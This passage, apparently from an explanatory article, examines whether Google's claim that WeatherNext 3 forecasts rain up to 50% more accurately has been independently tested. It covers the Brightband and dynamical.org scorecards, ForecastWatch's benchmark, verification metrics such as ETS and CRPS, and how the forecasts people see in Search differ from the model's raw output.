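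PARDIG's good results at tropical gauges provide only indirect support, because they concern estimates of rain that had already fallen. A forecast for tomorrow has to predict storms that haven't formed yet, and a better record of past rain doesn't make those storms more predictable.

Google could settle much of this by calculating separate scores for regions such as West Africa, the Amazon and western Europe. It already has the 2024 forecasts and the IMERG data, so it would not need to run any new forecasts.

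### Brightband's ranking

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published outside test of the claim that rain forecasts are up to 50% more accurate. The independent evaluation that Google cites supports a different claim.

At the start of its launch post, Google calls WeatherNext 3 the most advanced and accurate global weather model to date, according to live evaluations by the company Brightband. They appear on Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench*, a website that ranks AI and physics-based models and updates their scores daily. Brightband says it uses standard metrics and an open toolkit, so other researchers should be able to check its calculations.

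Google repeats the claim on its developer site but doesn't specify on either page which variables it covers, whether they include rain, by how much WeatherNext 3 led, or at which lead times. A model can lead on most variables and still be mediocre at rain. GraphCast outperformed HRES in over 90% of the cases its developers tested, yet it did worse than HRES on the main rain score in WeatherBench 2. First place on a general ranking therefore isn't evidence for the 50% figure. The ranking can also change, because the scores include new forecasts every day and rival developers keep upgrading their models.

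Brightband is independent of Google, but it is a company with commercial interests of its own. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Julian Green, formerly of Google X, launched it with three scientists in 2024 and that it had raised $10 million to develop a paid product and an open-source AI forecasting model. Rasp and colleagues thank a Julian Green in their paper. If this is the same person, the two teams were in contact before the launch. Such contact is common in a small field and doesn't make the rankings wrong. Brightband also has little obvious reason to favor Google's model over its own.

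### Other possible checks

The non-profit research lab dynamical.org runs a public scorecard that compares operational forecasts with measurements from surface stations. The lab's home page, *Cloud-optimized weather & climate data*, did not mention WeatherNext in early October 2026, but the scorecard would suit a test of Google's claim because it uses station measurements instead of a satellite estimate that a model may have learned to imitate. It also groups results by day of lead time, so it could give a separate figure for forecasts a day or more ahead.

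*How Metrics Are Computed* explains the scoring. The lab converts rain to six-hour averages and calculates CRPS over the last 90 or 180 days. It also uses several yes-or-no scores, for which a period counts as wet if it has at least 0.1 mm of rain an hour. One of them is the equitable threat score (ETS), which resembles the critical success index but subtracts the hits that a model would get by luck:

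ETS = (hits − lucky hits) ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms − lucky hits)

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 periods are wet, and a model forecasts rain in 120 periods and is right in 60. Forecasting rain in 120 periods at random would give 12 hits on average. The score is (60 − 12) ÷ (60 + 40 + 60 − 12), or 0.32. Without subtracting the 12 random hits, it would be 0.38.

CRPS would be the score to look at for an ensemble such as WeatherNext 3. The scorecard calculates its yes-or-no scores from the average of the members, which smooths out the rain. If 10 of 64 members forecast 6 mm in six hours and the rest are dry, the average is about 0.16 mm an hour. That is above the threshold of 0.1 mm an hour, so the period counts as a forecast of rain, although the ensemble gives only a 16% chance of it. The threshold is also so low that these scores would not measure how well the model forecasts heavy rain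 specifically.

ForecastWatch, a company that has measured the accuracy of operational forecasts since 2003, has begun to publish an annual ranking. The first edition covers June 2025 to May 2026, ending about three months before Google released WeatherNext 3. In *Turning forecast verification into a public benchmark*, Eric Floehr, who founded and runs ForecastWatch, writes that machine learning models are entering use faster than evidence of their operational skill is appearing. He has a commercial interest in saying this, but the description fits WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts well. If the next edition covers the following 12 months and includes Google, it will contain almost nine months of forecasts made since the launch.

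For Google's earlier cyclone model, Rasp and colleagues can cite an outside review, the US National Hurricane Center's report on forecasts for the 2025 season. They have no comparable report for rain, which is unsurprising because the new model had only just been released. Researchers can access the rain forecasts, so outside tests may follow.

### The forecasts people see in Search

Google's promise was about what "people will see", but all the published tests score the model's raw output. Google doesn't describe any tests of the forecasts shown in Search, Maps or Gemini.

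The rain forecast Google shows people can differ from WeatherNext 3's output, because Google has to choose or combine the model's three rain outputs and convert 64 ensemble members into a percentage, an amount or a cloud icon. It may also mix in other models, such as MetNet. Google's developer site still lists MetNet as its model for rain in the next 12 hours and says the latest version works globally.

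Each of these steps could reduce or increase the gain. A good correction might bring the displayed chance of rain closer to what gauges record. But if the app shows only "rain" or "no rain", much of the improvement in the probabilities will be invisible to users.

A researcher could test the displayed forecasts by saving the chance of rain shown for a few hundred towns each day and calculating the Brier score once the gauge readings arrive. Measuring the improvement would be harder, because nobody can now look up what Search showed before September 2026 unless someone saved those forecasts. Comparing this winter's forecasts with last winter's would not be enough, because one winter may be harder to forecast than another. For a fair comparison, the old and new systems would have to forecast the same days, and only Google can arrange that.
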